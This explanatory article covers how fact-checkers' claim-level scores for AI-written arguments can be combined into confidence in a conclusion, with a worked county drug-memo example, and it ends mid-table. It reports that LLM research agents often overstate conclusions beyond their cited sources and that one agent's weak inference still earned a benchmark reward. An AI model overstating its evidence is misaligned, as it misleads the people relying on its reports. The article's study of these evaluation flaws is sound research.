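# Combining uncertain premise verdicts into confidence in an argument's conclusion

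## Arguments, premise verdicts and the question of confidence

In logic and philosophy, an argument is a group of claims in which some (the premises) serve as reasons for another (the conclusion). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* gives a short example: Tom is happy only if he is playing guitar, and he is not playing guitar, so Tom is not happy. Arguments in reports and policy papers have the same parts, but they are longer and mix background facts in with the reasons.

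Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write arguments like these at any length. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *EAVer* that fluent answers may still contain plausible but unsupported statements. Researchers have therefore built checkers, programs that split a text into claims and judge them. A checker returns a list of verdicts or scores, but most readers want to know whether to believe the conclusion. Working that out from the list takes some logic and some probability theory.

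### Valid, sound and merely strong arguments

A deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. An argument can therefore be valid but unsound, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are false.

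The same entry gives an example that is more troubling for anyone who relies on fact-checking. Every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. During his papacy all three claims were true, so a claim-by-claim check would have passed them. The argument is still invalid, because a gardener living at the Vatican would fit the premises just as well. Checking the individual sentences can establish whether the premises are true, but not whether the conclusion follows from them.

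A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Finding a false premise removes a reason to believe the conclusion, but doesn't give a reason to disbelieve it. For example, researchers might argue that a drug will work in a new town because the patients there resemble those in the trial. If the patients turn out to be different, the drug may still work on them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an argument's premises may guarantee its conclusion, which makes the argument valid, or only make the conclusion more probable. A growing number of scholars cited there think that ordinary reasoning is mostly of the second kind, though others still treat validity as the main test of a good argument. Suppose that 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for one candidate and that Jones is a Republican in that town. Jones very likely voted for the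 candidate, though he may not have. An argument like this is inductively strong, meaning that true premises make a false conclusion unlikely but not impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the classic example, in which a thousand white swans in a row support the conclusion that all swans are white. Every premise can be true in this case, but the conclusion is false because black swans exist.

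Inference strength is the probability of the conclusion given that all the premises are true. It is 1 for a valid argument and about 0.97 for the argument about Jones, provided that nothing else about him bears on his vote.

That proviso matters because adding a premise can weaken a strong argument, though it can never make a valid argument invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. If we add the premise that Jones put up posters for the other candidate, the original premises stay true but no longer make the conclusion likely. So a checker could confirm every claim in an AI-written argument, and the conclusion could still be unlikely because of something the text left out.

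### How an audit turns a text into scores

An audit of an AI-written argument usually has three stages, which *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) calls claim extraction, evidence retrieval, and justification and verdict. First, a language model splits the text into short claims, each with one piece of information, a step known as claim decomposition. For example, "The drug, approved last year, cut admissions in its trial" becomes one claim about approval and another about the trial. Some systems also replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own. Next, the program searches the web or a set of documents for passages relevant to the claims. Finally, a model compares each claim with these passages and gives it a verdict or a score.

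Decomposing a text into claims can introduce errors before any checking starts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that decomposition often splits sentences too finely or causes "semantic drift", where the extracted claim no longer means what the sentence meant. If the text reads "the drug cut admissions among patients under 60" and the extracted claim drops the age limit, the checker is judging a premise that the writer never offered.

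Wang and colleagues respond by splitting only complicated sentences into parts and leaving simple ones whole. Their system then combines the verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the sentence. The sentence counts as refuted if any part is refuted, and as supported only if every part is supported. If a part lacks evidence, the system searches again. Combining verdicts this way is reasonable for a sentence that asserts several things, since it is true only if all of them are. But the method does not carry over to a whole argument, where the conclusion usually goes beyond the premises.

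Existing checkers mostly ignore that further step. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier systems process each claim largely in isolation, and they object mainly that this repeats the same searches for related claims. Their own system groups claims about the same people or events and lets them share evidence. It needs 3.14 searches per text on average, against 15.62 for the earlier system that used the fewest in their tests. But the groups are based on subject matter, and they do not record whether one claim is a reason for another or whether the conclusion would still stand without a particular claim.

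In many systems, the verdict is one of three labels: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence. Wang and colleagues trace this scheme to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark from 2018. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, uses a similar set of labels for the truth of a claim and adds a separate label for whether the agent's own working records support it. Other systems, including that of Zheng and colleagues, use only "supported" and "unsupported". Their "unsupported" label doesn't distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that no one has written about.

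Some checkers attach a support score, a number from 0 to 1, which may be a probability or merely a rating, depending on the checker. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker whose scores are meant as probabilities. Each claim starts at 0.5, before the checker has seen any evidence. Each retrieved passage starts at a value that reflects how trustworthy its source is, for example 0.99 for a reliable one. A model then estimates how likely a given passage is to support or contradict a given claim. The program combines these numbers to compute the probability that each claim is true given the evidence.

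Then it throws most of that detail away. A claim above 0.5 gets the label "true", a claim below 0.5 gets "false", and a claim at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified. A claim at 0.51 and a claim at 0.99 come out the same. From the labels Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute the text's factual precision, the share of its checked claims that are supported:

factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of checked claims

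This is a fair way to grade an encyclopedia-style answer, where each fact is useful alone, but it is much less informative about an argument.

A "supported" label is also weaker evidence of truth than it sounds, because checkers often pass unsupported claims. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens on FaStFact-Bench, a set of claims labelled by people. The small model Qwen3-8B, without search or special training, passed 89.72% of the unsupported claims. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.8, also without search, passed 42.11%. The system that Zheng and colleagues trained for the task had the lowest rate, 35.87%. The share of "supported" verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many of the claims being checked are unsupported, so it can be higher or lower than these rates.

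### Probability and the quality of scores

How confident should a reader be in an argument's conclusion, given the scores of its premises? For many arguments, the reader has to rely on the premises because the conclusion can't be checked directly. For example, a checker can look up when a regulator approved a drug, but no source yet has information on what the drug will do to a county's hospitals next year.

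Probability is the natural way to express an answer, though the word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: how far evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of things such as decaying atoms. Here a probability is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, and a justified confidence is one that matches the evidence. Under the standard axioms, the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so a reader who gives a premise a probability of 0.70 must give its denial 0.30. A reader can use the axioms to derive other probabilities from those of the premises, but they provide almost no guidance on how to choose the premise probabilities in the first place.

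A joint probability is the probability that every claim in a set is true. The claims' separate probabilities are not enough to determine it, because the truth of one claim can change how likely another is.

Two claims are independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability that a fair die lands on an even number is one half. It is still one half after someone reveals that the die landed on 1 or 2, so these two claims are independent. If someone instead reveals that the die landed on 1, 2 or 3, the probability of an even number drops to one third, so these claims are dependent. The joint probability of independent claims is the product of their separate probabilities.

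Two more terms describe how good a checker's scores are. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a checker is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims it scores at 0.8 are true. AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a checker gives two true claims 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims 0.7 and 0.3. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75.

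A checker can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving all four of those scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change, but it lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.45. Conversely, a checker that gives every claim 0.7 in a collection where 70% of the claims are true is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 (ties count as half) and it is useless for telling true claims from false ones. A reader who wants to calculate with the scores needs calibration above all, and a high AUROC does not ensure it.

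### The drug example

This invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A language model has written a memo for a county health department, concluding that "drug X will cut hospital admissions in the county within a year". A checker has split the memo into ten claims besides the conclusion and scored each one.

| Claim | Role in the argument | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| P1: The trial found the effect | Required premise | 0.95 |
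| P2: The county can supply the drug | Required premise | 0.90 |
| P3: Patients will take it as prescribed | Required premise | 0.90 |
| P4: The trial's patients resemble the county's | Required premise | 0.70 |
| Six further claims (approval date, trial size and the like) | Peripheral claims | 0.99 each |

A required premise is one without which the argument no longer supports its conclusion. For example, the case for the drug fails if the county cannot obtain it, so the drug's availability is a required premise. A peripheral claim is one that the checker has examined but the conclusion does not depend on. The approval date is peripheral because, if the memo says March and the true date is April, the memo should be corrected but the case for the drug is no weaker.

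The four required premises are linked, meaning they support the conclusion only in combination. For example, neither a successful trial nor patients who take every dose would give the county a reason to expect fewer admissions without the other.

The checker judged P2 and P3 against the same county health report, which covers the county's drug supply and how reliably its patients take their medicines. This is ordinary practice, and the auditing instructions in *AgenticFinBench* tell the auditor to organise the work around shared evidence, since one source may support several claims. But if the report is careless or out of date, both scores are unreliable.

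The memo's argument is not valid. The trial may have followed its patients for three years and found most of the benefit in the last two. All four premises could then be true even if admissions held steady for the first twelve months. The table shows the doubt about the premises, but it has no row for doubt about whether the conclusion follows from them.

The ten scores add up to 9.39 and average 0.94. With a cut-off at 0.5, all ten claims count as supported, so the memo's factual precision is 1. A health official about to pay for the drug needs the probability that it will cut admissions in the county within a year, which is not yet in the table.

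## Why a high average score can sit beside a weak conclusion

If the checker's scores are calibrated probabilities, the memo's average of 0.94 is the expected share of its claims that are true. The ten scores sum to 9.39, so the expected number of errors is 10 − 9.39 = 0.61. This holds even when the claims depend on one another, because expected values add up regardless of dependence. But the average does not measure the probability that the drug will cut admissions.

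### Where the average comes from

Most checkers that report a share of supported claims follow the method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore* to grade biographies written by language models. Judging whole sentences worked badly because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Failing any text that contained an error was no better, because a text with two thirds of its facts right and one with a tenth right both scored zero. So they scored each biography by its factual precision, the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported.

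Human annotators did this for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. An automated version of the score, with an error rate below 2%, then made it possible to compare 13 more models on 6,500 biographies. Checking these by hand would have cost $26,000.

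The average is well suited to showing how often a model states falsehoods and on which subjects. But Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind it: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies partly because these roughly meet the assumptions. The drug memo clearly violates the second assumption, since six of its ten claims are peripheral.

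Later versions mostly keep the equal weights. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same formula and restates the same assumptions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on medical questions, adds a penalty for contradictions by multiplying the share of supported claims by one minus the share of contradicted claims. If a source contradicts one of the memo's ten claims and supports the other nine, the memo gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 0.9. The score is the same whether the contradicted claim is the approval date or the drug supply. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects to the whole approach because it treats an answer as "a flat list of independent boolean fact-checks".

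The average also depends on which claims the checker lists and how it scores responses with none. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two scoring runs on the same response produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Responses with no claims normally count as zero, and leaving them out raised one method's precision from 0.101 to 0.781.

### What the average leaves open

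Suppose an argument has *n* claims, all of them required, with an average probability of *m*. The probability that all of them are true then lies between two bounds:

max(0, 1 − *n*(1 − *m*)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ *m*

The upper bound holds because all the claims can be true only if the least likely one is, so their joint probability can't exceed the lowest score, which can't exceed the average. The lower bound holds because the expected number of false claims is *n*(1 − *m*), and the probability of at least one false claim can't be larger than that, since every case with an error has at least one false claim.

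With 20 claims averaging 0.95, the expected number of false claims is one, and the bounds are 0 and 0.95. Both extremes are possible. Imagine that exactly one of the 20 claims is always false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every claim then has a probability of 0.95, but they are never all true. Now imagine instead that all 20 come from one source that is right about everything 95% of the time and wrong about everything otherwise. They are then all true with probability 0.95. If the claims are independent, the answer is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.36. (The individual scores can narrow the range, but the average alone cannot.)

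The range gets wider when only some claims are required. Suppose the official knows that the memo's ten claims average 0.939 and that four of them are required, but hasn't seen the separate scores. The probability that all four are true could be anywhere from 0.39, if the required premises account for all 0.61 expected errors, to 1, if the peripheral claims do. The memo is closer to the first case, since 0.55 of the 0.61 comes from the required premises.

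### Four sources of the gap

An argument can have a high average score and still be worthless if it combines a false required premise with many true peripheral claims. Suppose the county can't obtain drug X, but every other claim in the memo is true. The memo's factual precision is 0.9, even though its case for the drug fails. If the model adds ten correct sentences about the drug's history, precision rises to 0.95. Something similar happens in practice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of methods that write long responses, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a second test set, Alpaca-Fact.

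The gap can also arise when no single premise looks bad. Suppose getting the drug to patients takes three independent steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success. The plan then has a 0.86 chance of working. With 20 such steps, that chance drops to 0.36, but the average is still 0.95.

Sometimes the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, that counted how many documents in a collection discussed three topics together. It found 29, against about 51 expected by chance, and concluded that this confirmed a gap in the field because researchers had studied the topics in isolation. But papers on narrow topics tend to cluster, so almost any three such topics will appear together less often than chance predicts. The count was fine, but it was weak evidence for a gap. The benchmark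 still gave the run a reward of 0.82.

The remaining source is an unstated premise, which a checker can't score. The memo covers the drug's supply and whether patients will take it, but not whether the county's doctors will prescribe it. If they prefer an older drug, all ten claims can be true and admissions will stay the same. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts survive when several language models discuss a news story, and likewise found that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading.

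Whether a gap in an argument counts as a weak inference or an unstated premise depends partly on how the argument is written down. Once someone adds the premise "doctors will prescribe the drug", part of the doubt about the inference becomes doubt about that premise, which a checker can at least try to score.

### Falsifying the fact that matters

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested the dilution problem directly in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. To build a collection called VITALERRORS, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions from six datasets. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of each answer, removing the most important piece of information from one and falsifying it in the other, while changing as little else as possible. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer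 describes him as a leader of the Apache, and the falsified copy changes the tribe to the Sioux.

One alternative to plain factual precision has a model label each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important" for answering the question. Vital-claim precision is the share of vital claims that the sources support. A stricter check flags the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support.

| Measure | Type of question | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
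|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision (FActScore) | Single-answer | 82.58% | 82.75% | 76.63% |
| Factual precision (FActScore) | Open-ended | 83.62% | 83.58% | 78.84% |
| Vital-claim precision | Single-answer | 72.81% | 72.22% | 48.73% |
| Vital-claim precision | Open-ended | 82.69% | 82.88% | 75.40% |
| Answers flagged | Single-answer | 45.03% | 42.17% | 89.53% |
| Answers flagged | Open-ended | 52.70% | 45.48% | 73.79% |

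Falsifying the key fact lowered factual precision by about six points on single-answer questions. A drop of about this size is expected, because the average answer had about 22 claims and making any one of them false should lower precision by four or five points.

The flag appeared on most of the falsified answers, but also on nearly half of the originals. If half the answers in a batch were falsified, about a third of the flags would be on unaltered answers. Some of those flags are probably correct, since GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own. The flag was also less useful for open-ended questions. Their answers had about 11 vital claims on average, compared with four for single-answer questions, so there were more chances for at least one claim to fail.

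Neither precision nor the flag detected a missing fact. If anything, removing the key fact made a flag slightly less likely, because there was one fewer vital claim that could fail. Wanner and colleagues also checked responses against a separate list of facts that a good answer needs. This check flagged 68.10% of the single-answer responses with the key fact removed, but also 54.30% of the originals.

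It's unclear how to apply the vital label to an argument. In a trivia answer, the vital claim is the answer itself, which a source can confirm, but the memo answers the official's question with its conclusion, which no source can confirm yet. The label would have to go to the premises that the conclusion needs, and a model that ranks claims by relevance to the question may label other claims instead.

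### True statements in a misleading order

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading texts in which every statement is true. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a writer mentions the outing first, the text suggests that Amy provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 instances based on summaries of television episodes and books. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled their order, and the model wrote a new text one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the one before. The misleading texts have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest have the fewest events out of order. Human raters checked 200 of them and found that, at every level, at least 98% kept the original events intact and at least 96% changed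 the meaning.

A checker passes the test if it scores the accurate summaries above the misleading ones. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.5045, which is practically chance. Three checkers that work sentence by sentence did little better, with SummaC-ZS at 0.5162, SummaC-Conv at 0.5585 and AlignScore at 0.5663. A stronger model would not help the claim-by-claim method here, because even a perfect checker would find the same true events in both versions. Judges that read the whole text at once did somewhat better, and the best of them, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.6423.

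To improve on this, Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the facts:

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

Here α is the share of the text's facts that are events, *E* is the share of events that the source supports, and *D* is the share of descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", that the source supports. *O* is one minus the share of pairs of correct events that appear in the wrong order. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported by the source, but half the pairs of events are in the wrong order, its factual precision is 1 and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

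DoveScore's average AUROC was 0.6525, well above the other claim-level methods but only about 0.01 above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. On the hardest texts it scored 0.5787, slightly below the open model Qwen3-32B reading the whole text. The test texts are stories, not arguments, and all the judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better. Event order is only one of many ways true statements can mislead a reader, so the memo could list every event in the right order and still lead readers to overestimate the drug.

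### Research reports that go beyond their sources

AI systems also overstate conclusions when no one is trying to trick them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied what they call smoothing, where a report's conclusion has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they justify. One report concluded that image generators built on discrete tokens looked more promising than those built around Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It cited a paper in which the token-based model Emu3 beat the diffusion model SDXL in human ratings. But Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on another benchmark in the same paper. A checker that looks for a supporting passage would find the human ratings and pass the claim.

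The method extracts a report's main conclusions, then has two agents search all the cited documents, one for evidence supporting each conclusion and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the report materially overstates its evidence. In every case across seven systems and four datasets, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. The share was 23–32% for OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, 45–54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

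An agent that looks for qualifications will usually find some, so the exact percentages depend on the rubric's threshold. The differences between systems on the same rubric are more convincing. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as Luna or Sol, which gives the skeptical agent more text in which to find qualifications. Within a single system, though, Singha Roy and colleagues found almost no link between the number of documents and the amount of smoothing (correlation 0.03). Because the agents read only the documents that a report cites, the method misses any contrary evidence found only in documents the report didn't cite.

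### What the repairs fix

Giving important claims more weight only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the memo's claim about drug supply gets 40% of the total weight and turns out to be false, while everything else is true. The weighted average drops to 0.6, which is a warning, but the argument has no support left. Only a weight of 100% would bring the score to 0, and then the other three required premises would count for nothing. Wanner and colleagues also leave open where the weights should come from.

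Weights can help in a different way if they apply to facts the text should have included. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) collect facts from retrieved documents and have a model rate how relevant each is to the question and how central it is to the topic. They then compute the share of these facts that the response covers, weighted by importance. This could expose an unstated premise, such as one about what the county's doctors prefer to prescribe, but only if a retrieved document mentions it.

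A stricter rule fails the whole text for a single bad claim. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, which tests whether models stick to a document the user provides. A response counts as accurate only if the document and the request support every claim that needs support. Three models judge each response, and the final score averages their results. Because a model could score well by saying almost nothing, the judges also disqualify evasive answers, such as one that explains the Great Depression as a difficult time with many causes.

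With this rule, true peripheral claims can no longer offset a false premise. But it effectively treats every claim as required, so a wrong approval date would ruin the drug memo's score just as a failed trial would. The rule also works only if the judges notice the false claim. In tests, the three judges, using the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues selected, accepted 32% to 56% of the responses that people had marked as inaccurate.

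None of these rules measures how well the premises support the conclusion. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) assess this in *ReportLogic*, where trained annotators compare pairs of AI-written reports on eight aspects of their logic. These include whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the report states the warrant (the link that makes the evidence a reason for the conclusion) and whether it qualifies its conclusions properly. They also found that ordinary language-model judges often respond to superficial features such as length, which makes the comparison harder to automate. Since the annotators don't check the facts, they could still prefer a well-argued report with a false premise.

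| Repair | Diluted false premise | Many small doubts | Conclusion does not follow | Unstated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights on claims | Reduces it | No | No | No |
| Importance-weighted recall | No | No | No | If a source mentions it |
| Vital-claim precision | Reduces it | No | No | No |
| Flag for any failed vital claim | Closes it, if labels and verdicts are right | No | No | No |
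| FACTS Grounding's all-or-nothing rule | Closes it, if verdicts are right | No | No | No |
| DoveScore | No | No | Only for the order of events | No |
| ReportLogic's comparison | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The column for small doubts is empty because these methods either average or use labels. Twenty premises at 0.95 all receive the label "supported", so they pass even the all-or-nothing rule. To detect how small doubts add up, a method has to keep the probabilities and combine them without averaging.

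Some newer benchmarks make credit for a conclusion depend on the claims that support it. *Super Research* (2026) takes the share of a report's conclusions that have a complete chain of evidence and multiplies it by how much of the expected material the report covers. Dilution can still occur among the conclusions, since nine well-supported minor ones can make up for an unsupported main one. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with a graph that runs from pieces of evidence through intermediate claims to one conclusion, and a report earns points for its conclusion only if it supports every claim that the graph requires. Across 16 models, only 3.80% to 11.50% of attempts met this final requirement, though many of the reports scored well on general quality.

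Sun and colleagues could apply this rule because they built each question from its graph and so knew which claims the conclusion depended on. The county official has only the memo, so someone has to work out which of its ten claims the conclusion depends on.

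## Finding which premises the conclusion needs

The same scores can justify very different levels of confidence, depending on how the premises support the conclusion. Goddu (2003), in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, imagines Al and Bob each shooting at a target. Al hits with probability 0.9 and Bob, independently, with probability 0.8. The probability that both hit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but the probability that at least one hits is 0.98. An auditor therefore has to know whether the memo's conclusion needs all of its premises or only one before combining their scores.

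### Linked premises and convergent support

Yanal (1991), in *Dependent and Independent Reasons*, gives an example of linked premises: she is either in the kitchen or in the study, and she is not in the kitchen, so she is in the study. Convergent premises each support the conclusion on their own. In Yanal's example, smoking in a particular building carries a fine, and smoking also raises the risk of a heart attack, so it is against your interest to smoke there. Without the fine, the medical reason would be just as good.

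*CHECKWHY* (2024), a paper on verifying causal claims, joins linked premises with a logical "and" and convergent ones with a logical "or". Many arguments mix the two. Goddu counts five ways to group three premises into reasons: all three linked, all three separate, or any two linked with the third on its own. The memo's ten claims have 115,975 possible groupings, so an auditor needs a way to find the right one without trying them all.

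### Do the probabilities reveal the structure?

Yanal proposed a numerical test for whether premises are linked or convergent. Suppose one premise alone makes the conclusion 0.3 probable and another alone makes it 0.4 probable. The first premise leaves the conclusion 0.7 short of certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap, or 0.28. The total is 0.58, which he calls the ordinary sum. The premises are convergent if together they make the conclusion exactly this probable, and linked if the probability "jumps" above the sum. For the kitchen and the study, he assumes separate probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which have an ordinary sum of 0.55. Together the premises make the conclusion certain, so they are linked.

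Goddu objects that the test misclassifies simple cases. One is the argument that today is a weekday because the mail came and Tom went to work. The premises look like two separate reasons. If the mail comes every day except Sunday, its arrival makes a weekday 0.83 probable, and on Goddu's figures for Tom's schedule, his going to work makes it 0.88 probable. The ordinary sum is 0.98. But of the 470 days in Goddu's count when the mail comes and Tom works, 440 are weekdays, so the probability given both premises is 0.94. This is below the ordinary sum, so by Yanal's test the premises are neither convergent nor linked. If Tom instead works every weekday, nearly every Sunday and one Saturday in a hundred, the probability given both premises becomes 0.998 and the ordinary sum 0.97, so the same argument counts as linked.

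The sum works for Al and Bob because "the target was hit" just means that Al hit it or Bob hit it, and their shots are independent. The mail and Tom's commute are only signs of a weekday, and the probability of a weekday is already 5/7, or 0.71, without either sign. Summing counts that starting probability twice. For example, what Tom ate for breakfast and what his neighbour ate have no bearing on the day. Given either fact, the probability of a weekday is still 0.71, but the ordinary sum is 0.92.

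Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, object more generally that the usual tests for an argument's structure require a judgement of its strength, which logicians are supposed to make only after working out the structure. Freeman (2024), in *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, defends a test based on relevance. By this test, the premise that Martina scored in the 98th percentile is linked to the premise that such scores earn scholarships, because her score is a reason to expect her to get a scholarship only if the second premise is true, while her talent for soccer is a separate reason.

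Relevance also requires judgement, and *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) notes that the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) suggests that some cases may have no correct answer, though it still finds the distinction useful. The circularity is a smaller problem for an auditor than for a theorist, since the auditor has to judge the argument's strength anyway. If two readings of the structure are plausible, the auditor can calculate the result for both and report the range.

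### Testing the memo's ten claims

In the necessity test, the auditor supposes that a given premise is false and the memo's other claims are true, then asks whether the conclusion would still have support. The auditor should ask how much support is left, not whether the argument still has the right form, because, as Yanal points out, a valid argument remains valid when one of its premises is false.

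| Claim supposed false | What is left of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P1: The trial found the effect | No evidence that the drug cuts admissions | Required |
| P2: The county can supply the drug | A good drug that patients cannot get | Required |
| P3: Patients will take it as prescribed | A good drug that patients do not take properly | Required |
| P4: The trial's patients resemble the county's | An effect in a different kind of patient | Required |
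| Approval date | The whole case | Peripheral |
| Trial size | The whole case, as long as P1 is true | Peripheral |
| The other four background claims | The whole case | Peripheral |

Trial size is a less obvious case. If the trial had 40 patients instead of 4,000, its result would be much less convincing, and that would be a reason to lower the score of P1. Also adding trial size as a fifth required premise would count the same doubt twice.

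Testing claims one at a time can also miss convergent reasons. If a memo gives two good reasons for its conclusion, denying either one leaves the conclusion supported by the other, so both look peripheral. We can catch this by supposing that all the apparently peripheral claims are false together. Even if the drug memo has the approval date, the trial size and the other background facts wrong, P1 to P4 still support its conclusion, so these six claims really are peripheral.

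In the sufficiency test, the auditor assumes that all the required premises are true and looks for ways the conclusion could still be false. In the memo, the doctors' preferences and the one-year deadline are two such gaps. The auditor can cover each gap with a new premise or allow for it in the inference strength, but should not do both. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) automates part of this search by prompting a model to suggest unstated premises for each inference. A model asked for missing premises will usually produce some, so the auditor should apply the necessity test to each suggestion too.

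The redundancy test identifies premises that repeat another premise or follow from one. If the memo also included the claim that "the drug reduced admissions in its study", that would restate P1. Multiplying by 0.95 twice would give 0.90 and count the same doubt twice.

P2 and P3 come close to this. Patients can't take a drug that they can't get, so on a literal reading P3 implies P2. The auditor should therefore rewrite P3 as a claim about behaviour: patients will take the drug as prescribed if the county supplies it. Then either premise can be false while the other is true, and both belong on the list. (They still rely on the same county report, which makes their scores dependent but doesn't make either premise redundant.)

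The memo's list of four required premises therefore stands.

### When one reason is enough

Convergent reasons need a different formula from linked premises. Let *s* be the probability that a reason alone establishes the conclusion, which requires both that the reason is true and that it is strong enough. Each reason then fails with probability 1 − *s*. If the reasons are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these numbers, so:

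P(at least one reason establishes the conclusion) = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ)

For three reasons with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, this is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.94. The conclusion might also be true for a reason nobody mentioned, so its probability is at least this high.

Yanal shows why averaging is wrong here with the example of an economist and a fortune teller who both predict that the stock market will go up. He says it makes no sense to average a weak reason and a strong one into a moderate one. If the economist's forecast has an *s* of 0.6 and the fortune teller's has 0, the average is 0.3, but the formula gives 0.6 because the fortune teller's forecast doesn't affect the strength of the economist's.

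A required premise can itself rest on convergent reasons. Suppose the county can get drug X from a wholesaler with probability 0.8 and, independently, from a state stockpile with probability 0.5. If either source could cover every patient, the probability that the county can supply the drug is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which is also P2's score. If each source could cover only half the patients, the county would need both, and the probability would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

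An auditor who mistook the memo's four linked premises for convergent reasons would calculate 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.99985. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is about 0.54. Adding another required premise can only lower that probability, but the auditor would count it as another convergent reason, which can only raise the result.

### Several sources for one claim

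Suppose a regulator's review confirms that the trial found the effect. The review is more evidence for P1, so the auditor should use it to update P1's score. If the auditor instead listed the review as a fifth premise and multiplied by its score, their confidence in the conclusion would fall even though the review supports P1.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its method for assessing assurance arguments, which are structured arguments that a system has some property, usually that it is safe. The method uses fusion to combine several sources on one claim and logical combination to combine different claims.

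Herd and colleagues express confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, belief is *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. (This *s* is a count, unlike the probability in the previous formula.) Eight observations for and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If the claim had a probability of 0.5 before any evidence, half of the uncertainty is added to the belief, which gives a probability of 0.9.

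The table shows which operator they assign to each situation and what it gives for two assessments like this one.

| Situation | Operator | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, independent sources | Cumulative fusion | 0.94 |
| One claim, dependent sources | Averaging fusion | 0.90 |
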